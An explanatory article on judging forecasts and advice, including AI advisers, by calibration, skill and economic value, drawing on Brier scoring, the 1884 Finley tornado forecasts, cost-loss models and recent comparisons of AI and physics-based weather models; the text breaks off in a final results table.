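# Judging AI advice as weather forecasts are judged: accuracy, usefulness and the limits of both

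## What makes a forecast good, and what advice adds to it

Forecast verification is the practice of comparing forecasts with what happened. Weather services have done it since the nineteenth century, helped by the fact that they issue forecasts every day for the same places and learn the outcome within hours or days. The same methods apply to anyone who makes claims about an uncertain future, including the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people now consult about illnesses, business plans and family quarrels. It is less clear how far the methods carry over to such systems, because an adviser, meaning the person or AI system that gives a forecast or a recommendation, often does more than forecast. The user, meaning the person who has to decide, also wants to know what to do.

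In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three properties that can make a forecast good: consistency, quality and value. Consistency is the agreement between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement, not the agreement of an adviser's answers with one another. Quality is how well forecasts correspond to what people then observe, such as how close a predicted temperature is to the thermometer reading. Value is the benefit, economic or other, that users gain by deciding with the forecast instead of without it, as when a farmer uses it to save the hay.

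### Consistency, quality and value

A forecast can fail on any one of the three and still meet the other two. Suppose a television forecaster privately thinks rain tomorrow is 60% likely but reads out the weather service's figure of 30%, because she would rather not explain a disagreement on air. Suppose also that the service's computer model is more accurate than her hunches. The broadcast figures then match the weather over the season, and viewers who plan by them do well. Her forecasts lack only consistency, because whenever she and the model disagree, she reads out a figure she does not believe.

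JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference site maintained by a joint working group of meteorologists, illustrates poor quality with a computer model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region. Storms do form there, but not at the spots on the model's map. By most standard measures this is a poor forecast, because it put storms where none came and missed the ones that did. A forecaster who has to warn the whole region can still make good use of it. The site's example of a forecast without value is one of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. It is almost always right, but it helps nobody because anyone planning a journey there already expects clear skies.

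*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) opens its discussion with a line from Murphy: "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value". A forecast becomes valuable by changing what somebody does, as when a commuter takes an umbrella or a governor orders people out of a coastal city ahead of a possible hurricane. The same forecast therefore has a different value for each user, and a commuter who carries an umbrella every day gains nothing from even a perfect forecast of rain.

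The three kinds also differ in how easily an outsider can measure them. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, examined 590 forecasts of the day's high temperature in Oklahoma City. They could measure quality using only the forecasts and the thermometer readings. They could not quantify value because they had not studied the users, and they could not assess consistency because they did not know what the forecasters thought. They called this ignorance of the forecasters' judgements typical. Consistency is the only kind of goodness wholly within a forecaster's control, but others find it hard to verify. It is even harder to verify for an AI adviser, because people disagree about whether such a system has judgements at all. An outsider can at most compare the probability in its reply with a probability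 obtained from the same system in some other way.

Value is hard to measure for a different reason. Economists and meteorologists often calculate it for an ideal user who understands the forecast perfectly and acts on it without error. *What is the true value of forecasts?* objects that such calculations provide a benchmark but do not show what actual users gain, because people misread probabilities or do not know how good the forecaster's record is. Murphy's definition refers to benefits that decision makers realise, whereas a calculation for ideal users measures the value a forecast could have.

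Ignoring uncertainty is a common habit that damages all three kinds of goodness, although they are distinct. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy's verdict that it is "an extreme form of inconsistency" and generally reduces quality and value as much as possible. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely but announces "it will rain" has said something she does not believe, and a user who would have cared about the 30% chance of a dry day cannot recover it from the forecast. The same applies to an AI adviser that answers only yes or no.

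### Scoring a probability

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability forecast was right. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the 70% may still have been correct. Verification therefore requires many forecasts and a rule for giving each one a numerical score based on the outcome.

The most widely used scoring rule for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

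The squaring matters, because it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the forecaster believes the event has probability *p* and states *q*. By her own lights she has probability *p* of a penalty of (1 − *q*)² and probability 1 − *p* of a penalty of *q*². Her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *q*² − 2*pq* + *p* = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not contain *q*, so her stated probability does not affect it. The term before it is a square, which is never negative and is zero only when *q* = *p*. Her expected score is therefore lowest only when she states exactly what she believes. If she believes the probability is 0.7, her expected score is 0.21 if she states 0.7 and 0.30 if she states 1.

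Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Some sensible-looking scores lack it. For example, scoring by the plain distance between probability and outcome, without squaring it, rewards forecasters for exaggerating. Under that score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if she says so, but only 0.30 if she claims certainty.

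*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how badly a mismatch of this sort can mislead. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and had three imaginary forecasters predict it 100,000 times, each time with a single number. A statistician knew the process that generated the price and forecast its true mean each day. An optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician won easily on squared error. The pessimist came out slightly ahead of her on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and far ahead on absolute percentage error, while the optimist was best on error relative to the forecast. Nobody had told the forecasters which feature of their expectations to report, and different scores favour different features. Squared error favours the mean, for example, and absolute error favours the median. An evaluator therefore has to decide which feature to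 ask for, and choose a score that matches it, before the forecasts come in.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is also proper. It is minus the logarithm, usually to base 2, of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In practice, the two scores differ in how they treat confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.99 to an event that doesn't happen, her Brier penalty is 0.980 and her logarithmic penalty is 6.6. At 0.999, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.998, while the logarithmic penalty rises to 10.0. At 1, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. An evaluator who thinks false certainty is much worse than false near-certainty has reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

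Outsiders cannot see whether a forecast is consistent with what the forecaster believes, but a proper score removes one motive for saying something else. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, recounts that in the early decades of scoring, researchers used scores as a reward to get honest probabilities from human experts. He adds that the scoring works the same way whether people or machines produce the probabilities. But the motive disappears only if the score is the forecaster's actual reward. A presenter who depends on audience ratings and an AI system trained on users' approval have been shaped by different rewards, so the derivation above gives no assurance about either.

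### Skill

A Brier score means little on its own, because good scores are easier to get when the event is rarer. If an event happens on one day in a hundred, a forecaster who says 0.01 every day will score 0.0099, close to the perfect score of 0, without knowing anything about any particular day.

Meteorologists deal with this by measuring skill, the improvement over some simple reference forecast:

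skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts ÷ Brier score of the reference).

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who equals the reference has 0, and one who does worse than the reference has a negative skill, with no lower limit. The usual reference is the share of cases in which the event happens, called the base rate or, in meteorology, climatology. The forecaster who says 0.01 every day is stating the base rate, so her skill is 0.

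The choice of reference can change the verdict on a forecast. In the Oklahoma City data of Brooks and Doswell, the human forecasters missed the day's high by 2.80 degrees Fahrenheit on average. Someone who repeated yesterday's temperature would have missed by 6.62 degrees, so the forecasters improved on that reference by 58%. They improved by 8% on the average of two computer-based forecasts, which missed by 3.04 degrees. The 58% is what people gained over having no forecast, and the 8% is what the forecasters contributed once the computers had run. A claim that an AI adviser "has skill" is likewise incomplete without a stated reference.

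### Taking the Brier score apart

Two advisers can have the same Brier score for opposite reasons. Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. In a simple example, an adviser has answered 100 yes-or-no questions using only two probabilities.

| Stated probability | Questions | Came true | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 6 | 0.10 |
| All | 100 | 34 | 0.34 |

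In 82 cases (28 + 54), the adviser's forecast leaned toward the correct outcome and was off by 0.2, for a penalty of 0.04. In the other 18, it was off by 0.8, for a penalty of 0.64. The score is the average penalty across all 100 cases, which is 0.148.

*Reliability*, or calibration, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency that followed. Both groups have a gap of 0.1, so the term is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.010. Zero would be perfect. (The name is awkward, since a more reliable adviser has a lower reliability term.)

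*Resolution* is the average squared distance between each group's observed frequency and the overall base rate. The first group lies 0.36 above the base rate of 0.34 and the second 0.24 below it, which gives 0.4 × 0.36² + 0.6 × 0.24² = 0.0864. Higher resolution is better, so the term is subtracted.

*Uncertainty* is the base rate times one minus the base rate, or 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.2244. Someone who answered 0.34 to every question would get this Brier score.

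Putting the terms together gives

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty = 0.010 − 0.0864 + 0.2244 = 0.148,

as before. With the base rate as reference, skill is 1 − 0.148 ÷ 0.2244, or about 0.34. (That this equals the base rate is an accident of the numbers.) The adviser has removed roughly a third of the penalty that a person armed with the base rate alone would have suffered. The comparison is a little hard on the adviser, since nobody knew the base rate of these 100 questions until all of them had an answer.

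The reliability term shows whether a user can take the stated probabilities at face value. This adviser's probabilities are uniformly ten points too high. Events it gave a probability of 0.8 happened 70% of the time, and events it gave 0.2 happened 10% of the time. Its stated probabilities average 0.44, while 34% of the events happened. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, treats this gap between average forecast and average outcome as a separate term, "calibration in the large". In this example, it accounts for the whole reliability term.

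The adviser is worth consulting because it has resolution, meaning that its answers separate questions that come true seven times in ten from questions that come true one time in ten. An adviser who gave the base rate of 0.34 every time would have perfect reliability and no resolution. Bröcker makes the same point about climatology, which is always a reliable forecast but which few people would call informative. Good calibration alone is therefore little reason to consult an adviser. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) counts a forecast as useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, which is equivalent to having positive skill over the base rate.

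The uncertainty term does not measure the adviser's performance. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), which calls reliability "miscalibration" and resolution "discrimination", describes it as the general difficulty of the forecasting problem. For yes-or-no events, it is largest when the two answers are equally common. Comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions can therefore mislead. A score of 0.148 shows real skill in the example, but on a set where only one event in ten came true, uncertainty would be 0.09 and the same score would mean a skill of −0.64.

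Recalibration fixes reliability, the first of the two terms that depend on the adviser. Anyone with the table can read 0.8 as 0.7 and 0.2 as 0.1. The reliability term then falls to zero, the Brier score falls to 0.138, and skill rises to about 0.39. Resolution doesn't change, because relabelling the two groups doesn't move any question between them. Bröcker proves more generally that recalibrated forecasts have the best expected score anyone can get from an adviser's forecasts alone. Improving on that score requires new information about the individual questions.

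Suppose the adviser had instead said 0.1 for the first 40 questions and 0.7 for the other 60, with the outcomes unchanged. Its Brier score would be 0.498, about twice as bad as always saying 0.5. But its resolution would still be 0.0864, and a user who noticed that it had the groups backwards could turn its answers into forecasts exactly as good as the repaired ones above.

The repair needs a long record, though, because even a perfectly calibrated adviser would show some gaps between stated and observed frequencies by luck. On 100 independent questions split into these two groups, luck alone would produce a reliability term of about 0.003 on average. Perhaps a third of the 0.010 is therefore noise, and a user who corrects for all of it may overcorrect. The record must also come from conditions like the present ones. Bröcker notes that weather services can build such archives because they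 forecast for long periods under more or less stable conditions. A company that replaces the model behind its AI adviser every few months cannot assume that last year's table still applies.

The choice of proper score can also matter. On the logarithmic score, the same 100 forecasts have a skill of about 0.26 instead of 0.34. When one adviser's forecasts contain all the information in another's and both are reliable, every proper score ranks the better-informed adviser at least as high. In other cases, Bröcker warns, the ranking may depend on the score. Theory links scoring rules to the losses of people who act on forecasts, but no single score represents every user's losses.

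### What advice contains besides a forecast

Someone who asks for advice wants to know which action to take, and probabilities alone don't settle that. The standard theory of decisions, which Gneiting sets out, has four ingredients: the possible outcomes, a probability for each, the actions open to the decision maker, and a loss for every combination of action and outcome. The best action is the one with the smallest expected loss. Often the action changes the probabilities, as when a patient takes a drug, and the adviser then needs a separate set of probabilities for each action.

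Advice consists of predictions of what each option would bring, a weighing of those results against one another, and a recommended act. For example, suppose the motorway takes 25 minutes, except that one day in ten a jam makes it 85, and the back road always takes 40. A sales representative who makes the trip every week and wants to spend less time driving should take the motorway, which averages 31 minutes. A traveller whose flight closes in an hour should take the back road, because on the motorway she has a one in ten chance of missing it. The same predictions lead to opposite recommendations because the two drivers stand to lose different things.

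We can check the predictions by observing over many days whether the motorway jams about one day in ten, and every tool described above applies. A single day is very little evidence. If the traveller takes the back road and the motorway stays clear, the advice she received was still good.

Even predictions can be hard to check, because the user follows only one option. In this example, a traffic camera can show what the other road was like, because one car more or less makes no difference to a jam. With most advice, there is no way to observe the option not taken. A woman who moves to another city for a job never finds out how her old job would have gone if she had stayed.

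Weighing the outcomes is different, because no amount of traffic data can show whether missing a flight is worse than nine extra minutes a week in the car. The adviser can ask the traveller, and her answer is evidence of whether the adviser has understood her priorities. Whether those priorities are good is a normative question, meaning one about what is good or what a person ought to do.

Anyone can check much of a recommendation without waiting for the outcome, by recalculating the best act from the predictions and the weights. Researchers can also measure the advice's value, in Murphy's sense, by observing how people who received it fare compared with people who did not. They must first choose what to count, such as minutes saved or flights caught, and in choosing they give some outcomes more weight than others.

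Checking one part of the advice does not show whether the rest is right. Suppose the adviser puts the risk of a jam at 0.3, three times the true risk. The motorway now appears to average 43 minutes, so the adviser wrongly sends the sales representative down the back road. It sends the airport traveller there too, which is still the right choice for her. If she judged the adviser only by its recommendation, she would not notice the error in its forecast.

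Forecasters sometimes deliberately adjust a forecast to account for the consequences of being wrong. JWGFVR gives the example of fog at airports, where a missed event costs so much that forecasting fog too often may be justified. Scores based on squared error penalise this practice harshly, so the site suggests that a measure such as the hit rate, the share of actual fogs that the forecaster predicted, may be more useful. But as the site notes elsewhere, a forecaster can raise the hit rate just by predicting the event more often. The bigger objection is that an inflated forecast is really a recommendation presented as a forecast. It suits an airline for which fog is ruinous but misleads the taxi firm next door. An honest probability would serve both, provided that each knows the probability above which acting is worthwhile, which depends on the cost of protection and the loss it prevents.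 Where users cannot work that out, the forecaster can add a recommendation and leave the probability unchanged.

### Ground truth

All these checks need a record of what happened. This record, which an evaluator compares with the forecast or advice, is called ground truth. For weather, it usually comes from rain gauges, thermometers and satellite pictures of cloud. These instruments have errors, and a gauge samples only one spot in a district. Someone also has to define the event. Under World Meteorological Organization guidelines, "rain" means more than 0.2 millimetres, so a day of faint drizzle can count as dry. For one analysis, Brooks and Doswell sorted temperature changes into bands five degrees wide, partly to allow for uncertain readings and for differences across the forecast area.

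JWGFVR says that meteorologists usually ignore errors in the observations, "rightly or wrongly". This is reasonable when those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. But if one record in twenty is wrong, a forecaster who is certain and right every time will have a Brier score of 0.05 instead of 0, and the score won't distinguish her from a forecaster who really is wrong one time in twenty. As advisers improve, the records used to score them therefore have to be more accurate.

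The site adds that imperfect records can still show which of two advisers is better. That is reasonable so long as the mistakes in the records do not favour one of them. Outside meteorology this condition needs checking, because no gauge records whether a company "launched" its product by June or whether a patient had a certain disease. A person has to decide from the evidence. For a forecasting question, that person applies the rules for its settlement, meaning its official closing as yes or no. If a doctor records a diagnosis after reading an AI adviser's opinion, and an evaluator later uses that diagnosis to mark the adviser, part of the agreement between the diagnosis and the opinion comes from the adviser's influence on the doctor.

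## The 1884 tornado forecasts: low accuracy, real usefulness

Many of these problems first came up in an argument over tornado forecasts in the United States in 1884. Sergeant John Finley worked for the US Army Signal Corps, which then issued the country's weather forecasts. Twice a day from March to May, he studied the latest weather map and stated whether conditions in each of 18 districts were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Most of the forecasts covered the next eight hours, and some in May covered sixteen. In July he published the percentage that had come true each month, counting "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none. The figures ranged from 94.3% to 98.6%.

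Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells the history of the dispute that followed and pools Finley's results in a single table.

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. In September the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that anyone who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. An earlier letter to *Science*, signed only "G", said that "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could average 95% that way. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that Gilbert wrote that letter too, though nobody has confirmed it.

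Gilbert thought the forecasts showed encouraging progress, but he objected that Finley had treated the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult even though tornadoes are rare. He therefore left out the correct negatives and divided the 28 hits by the 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, which gives 0.23. To allow for luck, he then subtracted the hits expected from scattering 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions, which is 100 × 51 ÷ 2,803, or about 1.8. Subtracting this from both the 28 and the 123 lowers the result only to 0.22, so luck explains very little of Finley's success with tornadoes.

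The climatologist Wladimir Köppen preferred to look at what followed each kind of forecast. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts but only 0.85% of his forecasts of no tornado, while the base rate was 1.8%. Tornadoes were thus about fifteen times as frequent as usual after he forecast one and about half as frequent as usual after he forecast none. Someone who always forecasts "no tornado" cannot distinguish higher risk from lower. In the terms of the previous section, Finley's forecasts had resolution but needed recalibrating. Treated as certainties, they have a worse Brier score than the base rate, but read as probabilities of 0.28 and 0.0085, they have a skill of about 0.14.

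### When protection is worth its cost

A forecast that is wrong 72 times in 100 can still be worth acting on if protection is cheap. Meteorologists work out how cheap it has to be with the cost-loss model, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to the early twentieth century. In the model, a user faces one possible harmful event. Protection costs *C* whether or not the event happens. Without protection, the user loses a larger amount, *L*, if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't.

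If the probability of the event is *p*, protecting costs *C* for certain and not protecting costs *pL* on average. Protection is the cheaper choice when *C* is less than *pL*, that is, when

*p* > *C*/*L*.

The fraction *C*/*L* is the user's cost-loss ratio. A user who can prevent a $1,000 loss by spending $50 has a ratio of 0.05 and should spend the money whenever the probability of the loss is above 5%. W. S. Nichols, who joined the tornado debate in 1890, described the idea without the formula. He wrote that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might not justify an ordinary weather forecast, because the event's importance matters as well as its likelihood.

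Suppose a telegraph company has lines in all of Finley's districts. A tornado anywhere in a district costs it *L* unless a repair crew is standing by, and putting one on standby costs *C* each time. If the company follows Finley's forecasts, it pays for a crew 100 times and has none ready for 23 tornadoes, so its total cost is 100*C* + 23*L*. Never having a crew ready costs 51*L*, and always having one ready costs 2,803*C*.

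Finley's forecasts save money only for users whose cost-loss ratio is between about 0.0085 and 0.28. Following them is cheaper than never protecting if 100*C* is less than 28*L*, which gives the upper limit, and cheaper than always protecting if 23*L* is less than 2,703*C*, which gives the lower limit. These limits are the two tornado frequencies that Köppen compared. Protection isn't worthwhile above the upper limit even when Finley forecasts a tornado, and it is worthwhile below the lower limit even when he forecasts none.

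The table shows the company's expense over all 2,803 occasions at several crew costs, with *L* fixed at $1,000. The "perfect" column shows what it would pay if it had a crew ready only for the 51 tornadoes.

| Cost of a crew | Ratio | Never protect | Always protect | Follow Finley | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.005 | $51,000 | $14,015 | $23,500 | $255 |
| $20 | 0.02 | $51,000 | $56,060 | $25,000 | $1,020 |
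| $50 | 0.05 | $51,000 | $140,150 | $28,000 | $2,550 |
| $200 | 0.2 | $51,000 | $560,600 | $43,000 | $10,200 |
| $400 | 0.4 | $51,000 | $1,121,200 | $63,000 | $20,400 |

At $50 a crew, the company saves $23,000 by acting on Finley's forecasts and nothing by listening to the man who always says "no tornado", although he is right more often. The percentage of correct forecasts ranks the two forecasters wrongly here because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. A false alarm wastes *C*, whereas a miss costs *L* − *C* more than having the crew ready. These losses are equal only when *C* is half of *L*. For a user with that ratio, the percentage correct does rank the forecasters properly, and acting on Finley's forecasts is worse than ignoring them.

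The limits are less exact than they look. Finley's tornado forecasts came true 6 times out of 43 in March and 11 times out of 25 in April, so a company with a ratio of 0.2 would have lost money by following him in March and saved some in April. The tornado records were weak as well. Finley counted a hit only if someone reported a funnel cloud inside the right district during the right hours, and he admitted that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the territory. Some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported, which would put the upper limit above 0.28. Others may have been near misses. When George Curtis examined Finley's forecasts for June 1885, Gilbert's first measure rose from 0.21 to 0.40 once he took neighbouring districts into account.

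### Relative economic value

Savings in dollars are hard to compare across users, so meteorologists divide them by what a perfect forecast would save. The result is called relative economic value:

value = (*E*₀ − *E*) ÷ (*E*₀ − *E*ₚ).

Here *E* is the user's expense with the forecasts and *E*ₚ the expense with perfect ones. *E*₀ is the expense of always protecting or never protecting, whichever is lower, and a user who knows the base rate can tell which that is. A value of 1 means the forecasts are as good as perfect ones for that user, and 0 means they add nothing to the base rate. A negative value means the user would do better to ignore them.

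The forecasts have a value of 23,000 ÷ 48,450, or 0.47, for the company that pays $50 a crew. The value falls to 0.20 at a cost of $200 and −0.39 at $400. It is −0.69 for the company that pays $5, which should have a crew ready every time.

The value is highest when the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, here 51 ÷ 2,803, or about 0.018. Always protecting and never protecting then cost the same. As the ratio moves away from the base rate, one of these fixed policies becomes a better substitute for the forecasts. With *L* at $1,000, a crew costs about $18.19 at the peak. Either fixed policy then costs $51,000, following Finley's forecasts costs about $24,820 and perfect forecasts would cost about $928. Finley's forecasts therefore save about $26,180 of the $50,072 that perfect forecasts would save, a value of 0.52. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) includes value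 curves for AI weather models that also peak at the base rate.

The peak value of 0.52 and the recalibrated forecasts' skill of 0.14 describe different groups of users. Richardson notes that the Brier skill score equals the overall value for a population whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the members of such a population had followed Finley's forecasts whenever doing so saved them money, they would have made only 14% of the savings available from perfect forecasts, because most of them have ratios above 0.28 and would have gained nothing. The few real ratios that researchers have estimated are much lower. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. None of these estimates is for tornadoes, but if people at risk from tornadoes have similar ratios, the skill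 score greatly understates how valuable Finley's forecasts could have been to them.

### Peirce's two measures

The philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce had already calculated the figure of 0.52 in November 1884, without mentioning costs or users. He asked what mixture of knowledge and ignorance would produce a table like Finley's. Suppose an infallible witness answers a share *i* of the questions, and an ignorant one answers the rest, saying "tornado" at a fixed rate *j* whatever the weather. Together they will forecast a tornado on a share *i* + (1 − *i*)*j* of the occasions when one occurs and on a share (1 − *i*)*j* of the occasions when none does. Subtracting the second share from the first leaves *i*, which is 0.52 for Finley's table.

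The first share, the hit rate, is 28 ÷ 51, or 0.549, for Finley. The second, the false-alarm rate, is 72 ÷ 2,752, or 0.026. (This is not the same as the 72% of tornado forecasts that were false alarms, which has a different denominator.) The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is 0.523. Finley's results are what one would expect if the infallible witness had answered 52% of the questions and the ignorant one had answered the rest, saying "tornado" about one time in eighteen.

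It is not a coincidence that this equals the peak of relative economic value. Let *s* be the base rate, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, and measure the average expense per occasion in units of *L*. For a user whose cost-loss ratio is *s*, both fixed policies cost *s*. A perfect forecast costs *s*², because the user pays *s* on a share *s* of occasions. Someone who follows the actual forecasts pays *s* on a share *sH* + (1 − *s*)*F* of occasions and suffers the full loss on a share *s*(1 − *H*). The saving is then

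*s* − *s*[*sH* + (1 − *s*)*F*] − *s*(1 − *H*) = *s*(1 − *s*)(*H* − *F*).

A perfect forecast saves *s* − *s*² = *s*(1 − *s*). Dividing one by the other gives *H* − *F*.

Peirce called this quantity the "science of the method" and distinguished it from the "utility of the method", which is the average profit per prediction: the number of hits times the profit from each, minus the number of false alarms times the loss from each, divided by the number of predictions. In the cost-loss model, a hit gains the user *L* − *C* and a false alarm loses *C*. Finley's total is therefore 28(*L* − *C*) − 72*C* = 28*L* − 100*C*, which is what the telegraph company saves compared with never having a crew ready. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) point out in *Decision curve analysis revisited* that medical researchers now judge diagnostic tests by Peirce's second measure divided by the profit from a hit, which they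 call net benefit. At a *C*/*L* ratio of 0.05, a hit gains as much as 19 false alarms lose, so Finley's net benefit is (28 − 72/19) ÷ 2,803, or about 0.0086. That is equivalent to between eight and nine hits per thousand forecasts with no false alarms.

Peirce's two measures can rank forecasters differently. A more cautious rival might forecast a tornado only 20 times and be right 14 times. The rival's hit rate minus false-alarm rate would be 0.27, about half of Finley's. A company that pays $50 a crew would save more with Finley ($23,000 against $13,000), but one that pays $200 would save more with the rival ($10,000 against $8,000). Köppen thought that putting a prediction's worth into one number was almost as hopeless as doing so for a person or a nation. One number is enough for a single user with a known ratio, but there is no reason to expect it to suit the next user.

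### What the model takes for granted

The model has only two actions and two outcomes, and each combination must have a number. Palmer and Richardson accept that the loss may include human suffering, as long as someone can in principle put a number on it. In the simple version, protection prevents the whole loss, and the user cares only about average expense over many occasions.

Richardson shows how to relax some of these assumptions. If protection prevents only part of the loss, the user divides the cost of protection by the amount of loss it prevents. A $50 crew that reduces a $1,000 loss to $400 prevents $600 of damage, so the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.083. A user who could not survive a single large loss has reason to act at a lower probability than the average expense suggests. The user can also score outcomes by preference instead of money, giving the best outcome 1 and the worst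 0, then placing the others by choosing between hypothetical gambles. These preferences still have to be definite enough to yield numbers.

To be useful, a forecast must also predict the event that causes the loss. Finley's forecasts suit the telegraph company because a tornado anywhere in a district damages it. But if a tornado strikes one farm in a thousand in its district, a farmer's own risk after a tornado forecast is 0.028%, not 28%, and only very cheap protection is worth buying. Curtis saw a related difficulty in 1887, when he proposed replacing the fixed districts with a single area that forecasters would move from day to day. A larger area would include more tornadoes, but it would also alarm more people for each person it helped.

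Another assumption is that protecting against the event doesn't change its probability. This is a safe assumption for tornadoes, since repair crews don't affect whether one strikes. It fails for actions meant to prevent the event, such as taking a drug to avoid a stroke, because a record like Finley's gives the event's probability for only one of the two choices, acting or not acting.

Finally, the user has to receive the forecasts and follow the rule. A company that ignored a random half of Finley's tornado forecasts would get only half the savings. Most people in 1884 would have got even less, because the forecasts were not announced to the public. Three years later Curtis still hoped that a better method would justify announcing tornado forecasts, and according to Murphy the US weather service first issued them officially in the early 1950s. The 0.52 is therefore the most that Finley's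 forecasts could have been worth to a user, and there is no record here of anyone saving money by using them.

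## AI weather models ranked by score and by decision

Researchers can calculate how much modern weather forecasts would save a user, a figure that is missing for Finley's forecasts. Forecasts and observations exist for every day at thousands of places, so a researcher can imagine a user who acts on each forecast and add up that user's costs. The results matter to weather services, which now have competing systems to choose from. Since July 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI forecasting system beside its physics-based one. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, report that the AI system runs ten times as fast and uses about a thousandth of the energy, but in their comparison the raw physics-based forecasts scored substantially better at every forecast horizon.

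*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2026) compared the European centre's physics-based system with a different AI model, ArchesWeatherGen, over the year 2021. Both produce ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same day that differ in their starting conditions or in random elements. The share of an ensemble's members that predict an event serves as the event's probability. The physics-based system solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere, while the AI model learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a global grid, and advances its forecast one day at a time. Each supplied 50 members for up to 15 days ahead.

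### Three decisions written as costs

Raeth and Ludwig found no existing cost functions for weather-dependent decisions, so they wrote three of their own. A cost function gives the cost of each action under each outcome.

In the frost task, a farmer decides whether to protect a crop. An unprotected crop dies if the temperature falls to a critical value, which ranges from −4 °C to 4 °C depending on the crop. It is safe if the temperature stays at least three degrees above that value, and in between the damage changes in a straight line. If *d* is the share of the crop that would die without protection, the costs are

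cost without protection = 10*r* × *d*,

cost with protection = 10(1 − *r*) × (1 − *d*).

The number *r*, between 0 and 1, sets how bad a missed frost is compared with wasted protection. The farmer averages both costs over the 50 members and takes the cheaper action. If *D* is the average of *d*, protection is cheaper when (1 − *r*)(1 − *D*) is less than *rD*, that is, when

*D* > 1 − *r*.

So 1 − *r* plays the part of the cost-loss ratio, with expected damage in place of the probability of a tornado.

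Suppose the critical temperature is 0 °C and *r* is 0.6. Of the 50 members, twenty predict 0 °C or colder, ten predict 1.5 °C and twenty predict 3 °C or warmer, so *D* is (20 + 5) ÷ 50, or 0.5. The expected cost is 3 without protection and 2 with it, so the farmer protects. If the temperature then falls to 0.6 °C, *d* is 0.8 and the actual cost is 4 × 0.2, or 0.8.

The heat task has the same form. The critical temperature lies between 30 °C and 38 °C, and the action is to protect vulnerable people. In the wind task, the operator of an offshore wind farm either promises to deliver a certain number of tenths of the farm's capacity or switches the turbines off. A bigger promise earns more, but the operator has to buy any shortfall at a penalty. Surplus wind is wasted.

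### Expected costs and incurred costs

The simplest way to compare the two models is by their users' costs. Raeth and Ludwig also measured decision calibration, an idea from machine learning. A forecast is decision-calibrated if the costs a user expects when choosing an action match the costs that follow. The farmer in the example expected a cost of 2 and incurred 0.8, a gap of 1.2. Someone budgeting for frost protection has reason to care about this gap as well as the final bill. Decision calibration resembles ordinary reliability but compares costs instead of frequencies, so errors that don't affect the user's costs don't count.

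In principle, the comparison is between average expected cost and average incurred cost. Raeth and Ludwig instead took the gap for each forecast separately and then averaged the gaps, so that overestimates could not cancel underestimates. Like the plain distance between probability and outcome, this measure can give a falsely certain forecast a better score than an honest one. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and there is a true 20% chance of a frost that kills the whole crop, and otherwise no danger. With an honest forecast, the farmer leaves the crop unprotected and expects a cost of 1. The actual cost is 5 one night in five and 0 on the rest, so the gap averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. If the forecaster had claimed there was no chance of frost, the farmer would have made the same choice at the same actual cost, but the average gap would have been only 1.0.

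In the wind task, a user can also get a small gap by switching the turbines off. This costs the same small amount whatever the wind does, so the user knows the cost in advance. At long lead times, higher penalties made this choice more common and the gap smaller. The incurred costs are therefore stronger evidence than the gap. The table shows the main results for the AI model relative to the physics model.

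| Task | Days ahead | Incurred cost | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, low critical temperatures | 15 | up to 15% lower | up to 19% smaller |
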